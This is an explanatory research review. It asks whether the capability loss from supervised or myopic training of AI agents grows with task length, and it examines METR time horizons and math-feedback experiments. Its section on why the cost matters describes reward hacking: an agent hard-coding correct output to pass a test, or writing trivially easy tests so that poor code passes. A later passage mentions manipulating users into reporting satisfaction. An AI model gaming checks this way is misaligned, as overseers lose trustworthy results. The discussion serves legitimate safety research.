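# Does the capability cost of supervised or myopic training grow with task length in AI agents?

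## The training methods being compared and why the cost matters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing another, until it reports that the task is done. Developers can train an agent to copy recorded work, reward each step that looks good to a judge, or reward only the final result and leave the model to work out the steps. Some safety researchers favour copying and step-by-step reward because a person can check what that kind of training encourages. These methods may produce weaker agents, but nobody has settled how much weaker, or whether the loss grows as tasks get longer. Most of the evidence comes from single mathematics problems, while agents now work through tens or hundreds of steps of coding and computer use.

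### What an agent does in one episode

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fix bugs in Python code. They gave the starting model a small demonstration of the job. In the demonstration, a user reports a bug in a script meant to print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates a file, pastes the script into it and runs it. The script prints 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The agent works out that the loop that checks for divisors stops one number short, edits that line, runs the script again, gets the right list and submits. The agent issues six commands, so the task horizon (the length of a task in agent steps) is six.

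Each episode starts with an instruction to the model. At step t, the model picks an action aₜ based on the history hₜ, which contains the instruction and all the commands and outputs so far. The environment returns an observation, and both the action and the observation are added to the history. The complete record of the episode is a trajectory, τ, and a final check gives it a score R(τ) of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The model's policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), is the probability it assigns to each action given the history. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters.

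In real repair tasks, the check is a test suite. In one training task, a ten-row dataset in DeepChem, a Python library, still reported ten rows after the user had removed one. The reference fix adds one line, and the agent's fix counts if it passes a new test that fails on the old code. For the prime-number script, a test could compare the printed list with the correct one.

### The objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories. It maximises their log-likelihood:

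E over recorded τ [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

This formula doesn't depend on whether the script got fixed. A recording of a failed repair would count as much as one of a successful repair, so developers usually choose the recordings with some care.

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning builds the choice into the method. The developer runs a model many times, throws away the trajectories that fail the final check, and does SFT on the rest:

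E over sampled τ [ R(τ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Golubev and colleagues ran their starting model ten times on each of about 7,200 tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed, roughly 9% of the total. They also left out of the training loss any turn that had caused a formatting error. They therefore judged individual steps for formatting errors but otherwise looked only at the result, and real training recipes often mix these two kinds of judgement.

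Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model act and then raises the probability of whatever earned reward. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the quantity to maximise is the expected return over the model's own attempts:

E over τ from π [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action at step t gets credit for rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on to the end. In outcome RL every reward is zero except the last, which is R(τ), so with γ = 1 every action gets full credit for the final result. Golubev and colleagues trained their agent on a single number per trajectory, calculated by subtracting the average reward over ten attempts at the same problem from the trajectory's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those ten rewards. Every token (word fragment) in the trajectory got that same number, so creating the file got as much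 credit as finding the bug.

Myopic optimisation is the case γ = 0, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define it. Each action is then worth its own immediate reward and nothing else:

choose aₜ to maximise r(hₜ, aₜ)

If γ were zero and only the final result were rewarded, just one of the six commands in the prime-number episode, the submission, would receive any training signal. Myopic training therefore needs someone to supply a reward at every step.

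Process supervision fills that need by having people, or models standing in for them, give feedback on individual steps, so that rₜ is no longer zero at intermediate steps. But process supervision need not be myopic. Farquhar and colleagues trained on the same step rewards in two ways, once summing them over the episode and once using each reward only for its own step. Only the summed version gave the model a reason to set up later rewards. The judge can also consider a step's later effects when scoring it, as in their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

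The credit given to the third command, which runs the buggy script, depends heavily on γ. The command repairs nothing itself, but outcome RL credits it because it led to the repair. Under myopic optimisation, its credit depends only on how the judge rates running a script at that point.

### Three differences under one label

People often call the choice among these methods "supervised versus RL". That phrase covers three separate differences.

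| Method | Training signal | Usual source of trajectories | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on recordings | Copying | A person or a stronger model | None: all recorded actions count alike |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | Copying, after a pass/fail filter | The model itself, before training | Whole episode, through the filter |
| Process supervision, myopic | Reward for each step | The model itself, during training | One step |
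| Process supervision, summed | Reward for each step | The model itself, during training | Whole episode |
| Outcome RL | Reward for the result | The model itself, during training | Whole episode |

The training signal may be a recording to imitate or a reward to earn. The trajectories may come from another agent, or they may be on-policy data, which means that the model in training produced them. And the credit for a result may stop at the step that earned it or spread over the episode. (Working out which steps deserve it is the problem of credit assignment.)

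A common experiment compares SFT on a stronger model's trajectories with outcome RL on the trained model's own. If outcome RL performs better, either the reward or the on-policy data may explain the difference. The usual definitions do little to separate these explanations because they tie the training signal to the source of the data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the literature commonly describes SFT as training on expert-annotated answers and RL as reward-driven learning from the model's own generations.

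The supervision penalty is the capability a developer loses by training an agent with SFT instead of outcome RL, other things equal. The myopia penalty is the capability they lose by optimising each step alone instead of the whole episode, other things equal. An agent could have a large supervision penalty and a negligible myopia penalty, or the reverse.

### Filtered imitation is also a reward update

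The line between copying and reward is thinner than it looks. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that SFT on successful trajectories moves the model in the same direction as a policy update with a 0/1 reward. The proof is short. The gradient of the expected reward (the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest) is

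∇J = E [ R(τ) ∇log π(τ) ]

where log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions. Now sample N trajectories, of which N₊ succeed. The failures have R = 0 and drop out of the sum:

∇J ≈ (N₊/N) × [ average of ∇log π(τ) over the successes ]

The term in brackets is exactly the update that SFT makes on the successful trajectories. The success rate in front of it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

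Supervised training can therefore still select for outcomes. Suppose one sampled trajectory replaces the prime-number script with a line that prints the ten correct numbers. The test passes, so rejection sampling keeps the trajectory, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to do the same again, just as a reward of 1 would have. Corrêa and colleagues similarly conclude that when models train on outputs users chose to keep from earlier models, the users' choices act as an implicit reward function that may work against safety training.

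The filter can also account for most of the improvement. In the same paper, a small model was fine-tuned for five rounds on its own solutions to 1,000 block-stacking puzzles. The number it solved rose from 52 to 154 with the filter but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered fifth round used 4,017 solutions instead of 356. The filtered model also found many plans of up to 35 moves, while the original had mostly stopped at 20. This is weak evidence that filtered imitation can extend to longer problems, because the same puzzles were used for training and testing and the model wrote each plan all at once, with no feedback between moves.

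The equivalence holds only for one update on fresh samples, which matters for any comparison between filtered SFT and outcome RL. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning normally draws a fixed pool of samples from the starting model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that a model can overfit such a pool, while a method that keeps sampling from the improved model gets more successes to learn from. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward amounts to repeated rejection sampling and refitting, so one round of filtered fine-tuning is something like the first round of outcome RL.

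The methods also treat failures differently. When a developer subtracts the group's average reward, as Golubev and colleagues do, a failed trajectory gets a negative score and the model learns to avoid it. Filtered SFT doesn't train the model to avoid failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that this makes training more stable, because an objective without negative examples has an upper bound. But leaving out failures can also do harm. Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding trajectories that overrun the length limit during RL, because many of them come from agents stuck in a loop, and an agent that is never penalised for looping can come to loop more.

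Training methods can also weight tasks differently. If the developer averages over the correct samples within each task, the objective comes close to the logarithm of the success probability, according to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). With many samples, and relative to plain expected reward, a task the model solves 1% of the time then gets fifty times the weight of a task it solves half the time. Longer tasks tend to be solved less often, so this choice could shift results on the long tasks in question.

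SFT matches RL even less closely when the trajectories come from another agent. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on selected data maximises a lower bound on the expected 0/1 reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives this bound by writing the expected reward as an average over the teacher's trajectories, each weighted by u, the model's probability of the trajectory divided by the teacher's. It then replaces u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. This leaves the SFT objective plus terms that training cannot change.

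u and its replacement are equal at u = 1 and move apart as the model and teacher diverge. Because u is a product over steps, this gap can grow with task length. If a model gives each of the teacher's actions 5% more probability than the teacher does, u is 1.05 after one step and the replacement is almost exact. After fifty steps, u is about 11.5 and the replacement is 3.4. Such a loose bound is a reason to look at long tasks separately, though it does not prove that the agent will be weak.

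### Why the cost matters

The safety case for step-by-step targets starts from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. The hard-coded list of primes is a one-step hack, and a reviewer who reads the edit will catch it. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about hacks that take several steps. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can make them correct but trivially easy, and then write poor code that passes. Outcome RL reinforces writing the easy tests because they lead to a later reward. Myopic optimisation does not pass that reward back to the earlier step, so the tests themselves have to look good to the overseer.

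David Lindner, a co-author of that paper, argued for short steps in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan. He said that ten steps give a model far more ways to mislead an overseer than one step does, and that a long run can lead it into situations that people do not understand at all. He placed the methods on a range from pure imitation to full outcome RL, along which safety decreases as performance increases, and vice versa.

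The argument has gaps, because myopic training does not remove one-step hacks and filtered imitation still lets outcomes influence training through the filter. Farquhar and colleagues also expect a myopic agent to earn less reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, since it cannot learn a good strategy unless an overseer foresaw its merit. They advised against using the method at all for the systems of early 2025.

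Developers are less likely to adopt a safer training method if it makes agents much worse at the work they care about, which increasingly consists of long tasks. An agent's actions are also hardest for an overseer to follow on long tasks. If the capability loss grew with task length, it would be largest on the tasks for which people propose these methods.

The question is whether the supervision penalty or the myopia penalty grows with the task horizon, and a small penalty on short problems cannot answer it. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending when a reward or a response from the environment arrives. By that count, a forty-line mathematics solution is one step, and Golubev and colleagues likewise treat such problems as a degenerate case with a single action. With one step, the immediate reward is the whole return, so γ has no later rewards to discount and the myopia penalty is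 zero by construction. Researchers can reward each line separately, but no new information comes back between lines, unlike when an agent runs a script and sees its output.

The penalty may not grow with task length, because length hurts outcome RL as well. In the later stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues allowed up to 80 turns per attempt but gave each attempt only one pass-or-fail result, and they describe the resulting updates as potentially noisy and inefficient. A judge scoring every step would provide up to 80 signals for the same attempt. If those scores are reasonably accurate, the advantage of outcome RL could shrink on longer tasks.

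## How to measure whether the cost grows

Whether the penalty grows with task length depends partly on the scale a researcher chooses. Suppose an agent trained with method A gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one trained with method B does so with probability 0.98. If the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the task, an agent with a per-step success rate of p completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

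| Steps | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 2.76 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 4.7 | 21 |

The gap in success rates peaks at about 25 points, near 69 steps, and then falls, even though B's per-step success rate is one point lower throughout. A researcher who tested the agents at 10 and 50 steps would therefore report that the penalty grows with length, while one who tested at 100 and 300 steps would report that it shrinks.

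The ratio of success rates equals (0.99/0.98)ⁿ, so it grows exponentially with n. Any fixed per-step difference, however small, produces exponential growth in this ratio, so the growth alone doesn't show that the difference is large.

A comparison of horizons gives a third answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve pⁿ = s to find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to s:

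H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a required success rate of s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps for A and 34 for B. At s = 0.8, it is about 22 for A and 11 for B. A can handle tasks about twice as long as B can at any required success rate, so the penalty is constant when measured as a ratio of horizons.

### A constant per-step deficit as the null hypothesis

Each of these scales is valid for some purpose. For example, the gap matters to a company whose tasks take 50 steps, because choosing B would mean 24 fewer successes in every hundred tasks. But the gap and the ratio both change with task length even when length has no effect on how the two methods compare at each step.

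A sensible null hypothesis is that the per-step deficit is constant, and longer tasks merely give the agent more chances to make the same mistakes. The penalty grows beyond this effect only if the per-step deficit implied by the results widens as tasks get longer. That would suggest that long tasks require something the weaker method fails to teach, such as preparing for later steps.

The implied per-step success rate is the nth root of the success rate on tasks of n steps. The per-step deficit can grow while the raw gap in task success shrinks, or the reverse. If B's per-step rate drops to 0.97 on 200-step tasks while A's stays at 0.99, A solves 13% of them and B solves 0.2%. That 13-point gap is about half the gap at 50 steps, although the per-step deficit has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. If B's rate instead improves to 0.985 on 50-step tasks, the gap rises from 9 points at ten steps to 14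 at 50, although the deficit has halved to 0.005.

The null is a simplified baseline. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. An implied per-step rate is therefore best read as an average over the whole task.

### What makes a task long

Researchers measure task length in agent turns, in tokens, or in the time a person would need, and these measures can give very different lengths for the same task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole-number value, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. A hundred words could arrive as a hundred turns of one word or as ten turns of ten, so the number of turns could differ tenfold for the same number of additions. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 additions in a single turn, using one long stretch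 of reasoning.

Turns are the natural unit of task length for measuring the myopia penalty, because myopic training cuts off credit between one turn and the next. Tokens are a better measure of compute and of how much text the agent has to keep track of. The time a human would need for the task has the advantage of not depending on the agent.

The number of turns a task takes depends on the agent. One agent may take 8 turns to fix a bug, and another may take 30. If a researcher sorts results by the turns each agent actually took, an easy task will be counted as long if the agent wastes many turns on it. It is better to set each task's length beforehand, for example as the median number of turns in a third agent's successful runs.

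Task length is also different from the turn budget, which is the number of turns an agent may use before the run is cut off. Repairing the prime-number script is a six-step task whether the budget is 10 turns or 80. If an agent does better with a larger budget, it needed more turns, but its tasks are still the same length.

Difficulty is also separate from length. A one-line repair can be hard if the cause of the bug is obscure, while renaming a function in fifty files is long but easy. In most collections of real tasks, though, the longer tasks probably also have harder steps. A penalty that rises with length in such a collection may be caused by the harder steps rather than by length.

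One way to separate the two is to build long tasks from short ones. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer feeds into the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's pay of $10 sets the price of a wallet at $100, the buyer is $5 short, and that 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter. The researchers could lengthen the chain using the same pool of problems. They call this an explicit horizon, in contrast to competition problems, which need many dependent steps but don't specify how many.

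Whether a series of problems counts as one long task depends on how the problems are linked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group, produces the best-known measurements in human time. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this figure, the 50% time horizon, and put it at around 110 minutes for leading models of the time. The figure is a property of a model, unlike a task horizon, which is a property of a task. It also doesn't directly measure how long an agent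 works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A researcher could fit this curve to the results of agents trained with each of two methods. If the slopes are equal, the ratio of the two horizons is the same at every success rate, as it was for the agents with rates of 0.99 and 0.98. If the slopes differ, the penalty changes with task length. For example, agent A might have a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, while agent B has a horizon of 30 minutes and a slope of 2. Both would complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, so a test on those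 tasks would find no penalty. On 60-minute tasks, A would succeed 50% of the time and B 20%.

Differences in slope between models are hard to detect in METR's data. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. A shared slope may be suitable for ranking models, but it would be wrong here because using one would mean assuming that the slopes are equal, which is the null hypothesis the comparison is meant to test.

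The shape of the curve raises a further complication. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up that default. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task, and had found a falling rate for every model. The standard form of the curve is

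P(success) = exp( −(λt)ᵏ )

where k = 1 gives Ord's original model. Most models had a k of about 0.6, and better models differed mainly in having a lower λ.

With k at 0.6, a tenfold increase in task length cuts the average failure rate per minute by about 60%. If this holds for both methods, the difference between their per-minute rates also shrinks, even though neither method has improved relative to the other. The ratio of their horizons stays constant as long as they share the same k. When failure rates change with task length in this way, a constant horizon ratio is a safer null hypothesis than a constant difference per step.

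Part of the fall in the failure rate may come from averaging easy and hard tasks together. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks that an agent always solves keep the average success rate up as length increases, so a falling failure rate does not prove that the agent becomes more reliable partway through a task.

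The horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. METR had only about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too little evidence to set a firm upper limit on its ability. Removing the public tasks cut its estimated horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The problem persisted in November 2026, when METR's researchers published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

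The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less when comparing two methods on the same tasks, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, both horizons are too long by that factor and their ratio stays the same. Errors that vary with task length do not cancel, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people on harder tasks, which would cause such an error.

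The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. A study that compared training methods on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks might find the same capability loss at both lengths simply because the tasks were about equally hard.

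### Floors, ceilings and partial credit

On very short tasks, both methods may score so well that a test cannot separate them, which is called a ceiling effect. In the running-total experiment, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the best of them fell below 50% within 15 turns.

On very long tasks, success rates can be too low to measure. At 300 steps, method B solves about one task in 430, so a test with 100 such tasks would most likely record no successes, and a per-step rate can't be estimated from zero successes. Task lengths are useful when both methods sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, though how many tasks a test needs is a separate calculation.

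Fitting a curve does not remove these problems. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks. A few odd results on short tasks could distort a comparison of training methods in the same way.

Partial credit may keep scores from falling close to zero, but it changes what they measure. Sinha and colleagues distinguish task accuracy, which requires every step so far to be right, from step accuracy, which requires only that the latest step be right given the state before it. For the same two agents at 300 steps, A leads B by about 5 points on task accuracy, by 1 point on step accuracy, and by 15 points (31% to 16%) if the score is the share of the task finished before the first error.

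Partial credit may also favour agents trained on a judge's scores for each step, because they are likely to do well on a test that scores steps in a similar way, whether or not they finish the task.

Pass-or-fail scores can instead favour outcome RL, because any reward hacks that pass count as capability and make the supervision penalty look larger than it is. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon, and comparisons of training methods need the same precaution.

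### Equal data, equal compute or convergence

"Other things equal" can mean that both methods used the same amount of data, used the same amount of computing, or trained until they stopped improving. The measured penalty can depend on which meaning is used. Golubev and colleagues kept about one attempt in eleven for rejection-sampled fine-tuning, so the method used about eleven times as many runs as training examples.

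The difference matters more as tasks get longer. An agent with B's per-step rate needs an average of 1.2 attempts per success at 10 steps, 7.5 at 100 steps and about 430 at 300 steps, and each attempt also takes longer. Under a fixed budget, any method that learns from its own successes can end up with too few of them. SFT on a teacher's recordings avoids this problem if the recordings already exist. A comparison at equal compute could therefore show the supervision penalty shrinking with task length, even if outcome RL would perform much better with enough training.

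Comparing methods at convergence is the best test of what they can eventually teach, but it takes a lot of compute, and a curve that has levelled off may rise again if the training tasks change. Comparing them at equal training compute is closer to the choice a developer faces. Motwani and colleagues did this in one of their comparisons so that their main method, which trains in several stages, could not win merely by training for longer. If a study reports results at several points in training, readers can see whether the gap between methods is still closing.

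### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Do the methods differ only in the training signal or only in the reach of credit, or did the source of the trajectories change too?
- Did the researchers fix each task's length before the test, in a unit that does not depend on which agent is running?
- As length increases, do the turn budget and the difficulty of each step stay the same?
- Are there success rates for both methods at several lengths, away from 0% and 100%?
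- After conversion to per-step rates or horizons, does the deficit still widen, and by more than the uncertainty in the results?
- Is the score pass-or-fail or partial credit, and did anyone check the passes for reward hacks?
- Did the methods get equal data or equal compute, and had both stopped improving?

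## What experiments on single mathematics problems show

The impression that safer supervision reduces capability only slightly comes largely from two experiments, published in 2022 and 2023. Both compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each line of the working.

### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

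In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with written solutions. They trained one copy with SFT on the written solutions. They gave another copy only five of those solutions, as examples in its prompt, and had it attempt each problem 96 times. They then fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle up to five times. They call this RL on the final answer. It is also rejection-sampled fine-tuning with fresh samples each round.

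Two more copies started with SFT and then trained on samples picked by a reward model (a model that scores solutions). One copy's reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, and it picked the best of 96 complete solutions. The other copy's reward model was trained on human judgements of individual steps, and it picked the best of 96 candidates for each step before the solution continued.

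The first three columns of figures below give the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. The last column gives the share of right answers after weighted voting that contained at least one wrong step.

| Training | One attempt | Majority vote of 96 | Vote weighted by a reward model | Right answer, faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on written solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
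| Final-answer RL | 36.4% | 23.5% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then RL on whole solutions | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then RL on single steps | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of feedback lead to similar rates of wrong answers, but that result depends on choosing each model's answer by a vote over 96 attempts. When each model gave a single answer, final-answer RL beat SFT by almost five points. An agent that edits files or sends messages usually can't take a vote over 96 finished attempts.

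The last two rows come closest to measuring the myopia penalty. Training on single steps lowered performance by about three points when the model had one attempt, and by almost nothing under voting. The comparison is rough because the two reward models learned from different labels. The step labels also partly depended on later steps, since annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it.

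Final-answer RL produced worse reasoning than SFT. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The RL model got the right total for two days, 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". By majority vote of the raters, 19.8% of the RL model's right answers contained a wrong step, against 11.4% for SFT. These rates are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to see an error, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

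The experiment also provides evidence that the two kinds of feedback are unusually similar in mathematics. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human labels on steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the working, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge in areas where bad behaviour can raise the score, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

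### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reached a stronger conclusion on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. They trained a process reward model to predict people's labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and an outcome reward model on final answers alone. When each model picked one solution per test problem from a large pool, the process model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of the outcome model. Its lead grew with the size of the pool. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

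The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Step feedback still gave better results at every amount of data. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and the researchers described this result as a negative alignment tax.

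But the reward models only chose among solutions written by one fixed model at each scale, and nobody trained a policy with them. Lightman and colleagues say this explicitly and leave RL on the solution-writing model for later work. The selection wasn't myopic either, because the process model ranked whole solutions, scoring each by the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. The experiment shows that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions, but not how capable a model would become by training on its scores, partly because a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

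Their explanation for the result is that nearly every sampled solution to a hard problem contains an error, so marking the whole solution wrong gives little information, while a step label shows where the error is. If so, outcome RL could lose some of its advantage on longer tasks.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of step feedback did about as well as a large amount of answer feedback, and step feedback did better only as they added more of it.

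### Outcome rewards at large scale

By 2025, outcome RL had produced much stronger results than either experiment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developer DeepSeek trained a large model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The model saw no demonstrations during this training. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

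DeepSeek had also tried process reward models. It had trouble dividing general reasoning into steps and judging whether each step was correct, and it reports that models inevitably learn to exploit a learned reward model during large-scale RL. It decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computing. DeepSeek explains why it abandoned the approach but does not report a controlled comparison, so we can't estimate the size of the myopia penalty from its account.

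DeepSeek ran a controlled comparison between SFT and outcome RL, and SFT did better. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of outcome RL. It trained another with only SFT, on 800,000 samples generated with R1, the full model it had built by alternating SFT and RL.

| Test | Outcome RL | SFT on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
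|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Taken at face value, the supervision penalty is negative, by almost 26 points on AIME.

### Teacher inheritance

The SFT copy learned from R1, which had been trained with outcome RL. That kind of training had taught DeepSeek's large models to check their work and abandon approaches that failed. R1's outputs contain these habits, so a student trained to imitate them acquires the habits without outcome RL of its own, which can be called teacher inheritance.

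The table therefore compares outcome RL on a 32-billion-parameter model with outcome RL on a model about twenty times larger, followed by training a small model to copy it. The comparison is useful to a developer who has R1 and wants a good small model cheaply, but it doesn't show how capable models would be if nobody used outcome RL. SFT looks cheap only if the cost of training R1 is left out. The student also scored below its teacher on all four tests, and DeepSeek expects that further advances may still need larger-scale RL.

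Imitating a model trained with RL on results also weakens the safety case for imitation. The teacher's training rewarded steps that worked, whether or not an overseer would have approved of them. If the teacher learned a reward hack and the hack appears in the recordings, the student can learn it too. A developer could avoid this by using human-written solutions, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that students of strong models consistently outperform models trained on human-written data. A supervision penalty might therefore reappear without an RL-trained teacher.

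Inheritance can also happen through pretraining, because text from reasoning models now circulates online. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran outcome RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned model from the same family. The two models' training differed in more than the kind of signal, so outcome RL may not account for the whole gap.

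Clean comparisons of SFT and RL have become harder to find. Jiang and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that developers increasingly combine the two and generate training data with capable open-weight models (models that anyone can download). R1, for example, was trained with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then SFT on filtered samples, then more RL. Its scores on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench after each stage were 23%, 30%, 33% and 34%. On the easy problems, it had already reached 99.5% after the first stage, so a test of only easy problems would have shown almost no benefit from RL.

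### Several attempts at the same problem

A mathematics problem spread over several turns can still be quite unlike an agent's work. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used outcome RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In single-turn training, the model gave one answer per problem. In multi-turn training, if the answer was wrong, the model got a stock message saying so and asking it to reflect and try again.

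The researchers then gave each model up to eight tries in one conversation, and they did about equally well. The model with multi-turn training did worse on separate attempts with no feedback. That gap narrowed when the reward shrank with each retry, with a correct second answer earning 63% as much as a correct first one. Single-turn training was therefore enough for both settings.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. They say a task has complete information if the earlier turns add almost nothing to what the last answer and the verdict on it reveal:

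H(answer | last response, feedback) ≈ H(answer | whole history)

A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong can go back to the question and start again, since everything it needs is there. Because earlier turns contribute so little to later ones, training that ignores the connection between them should have a myopia penalty close to zero on such tasks, however many turns they take.

The experiment was small, and it is harder to interpret because the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero. That setting normally makes a model repeat the same answer, so eight separate attempts may have amounted to little more than one. The researchers also define a turn as ending when a user judges the final answer, with tool calls as steps within it. Their finding is therefore about retries and doesn't cover the commands an agent uses to collect new information. In the DeepChem repair, for instance,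 the bug report doesn't contain the faulty code, so the agent has to find and read it before it can fix anything.

### What a mathematics problem lacks

Ordinary mathematics problems leave out several things that agents have to deal with:

- An environment that changes. A question reads the same after ten lines of working as it did at the start, but an agent that installs a package or edits a file faces different conditions at its next step.
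- Information to gather. A repair agent must decide which files to open, and opening the right one achieves nothing until a later step makes use of it.
- Irreversible actions. A solver can abandon a line of algebra, but an agent can't unsend an email or restore a file that it deleted without a backup.
- Recovery from its own errors. A solver can begin again from the question, whereas an agent at turn 40 usually has to repair whatever it did in the first 39.

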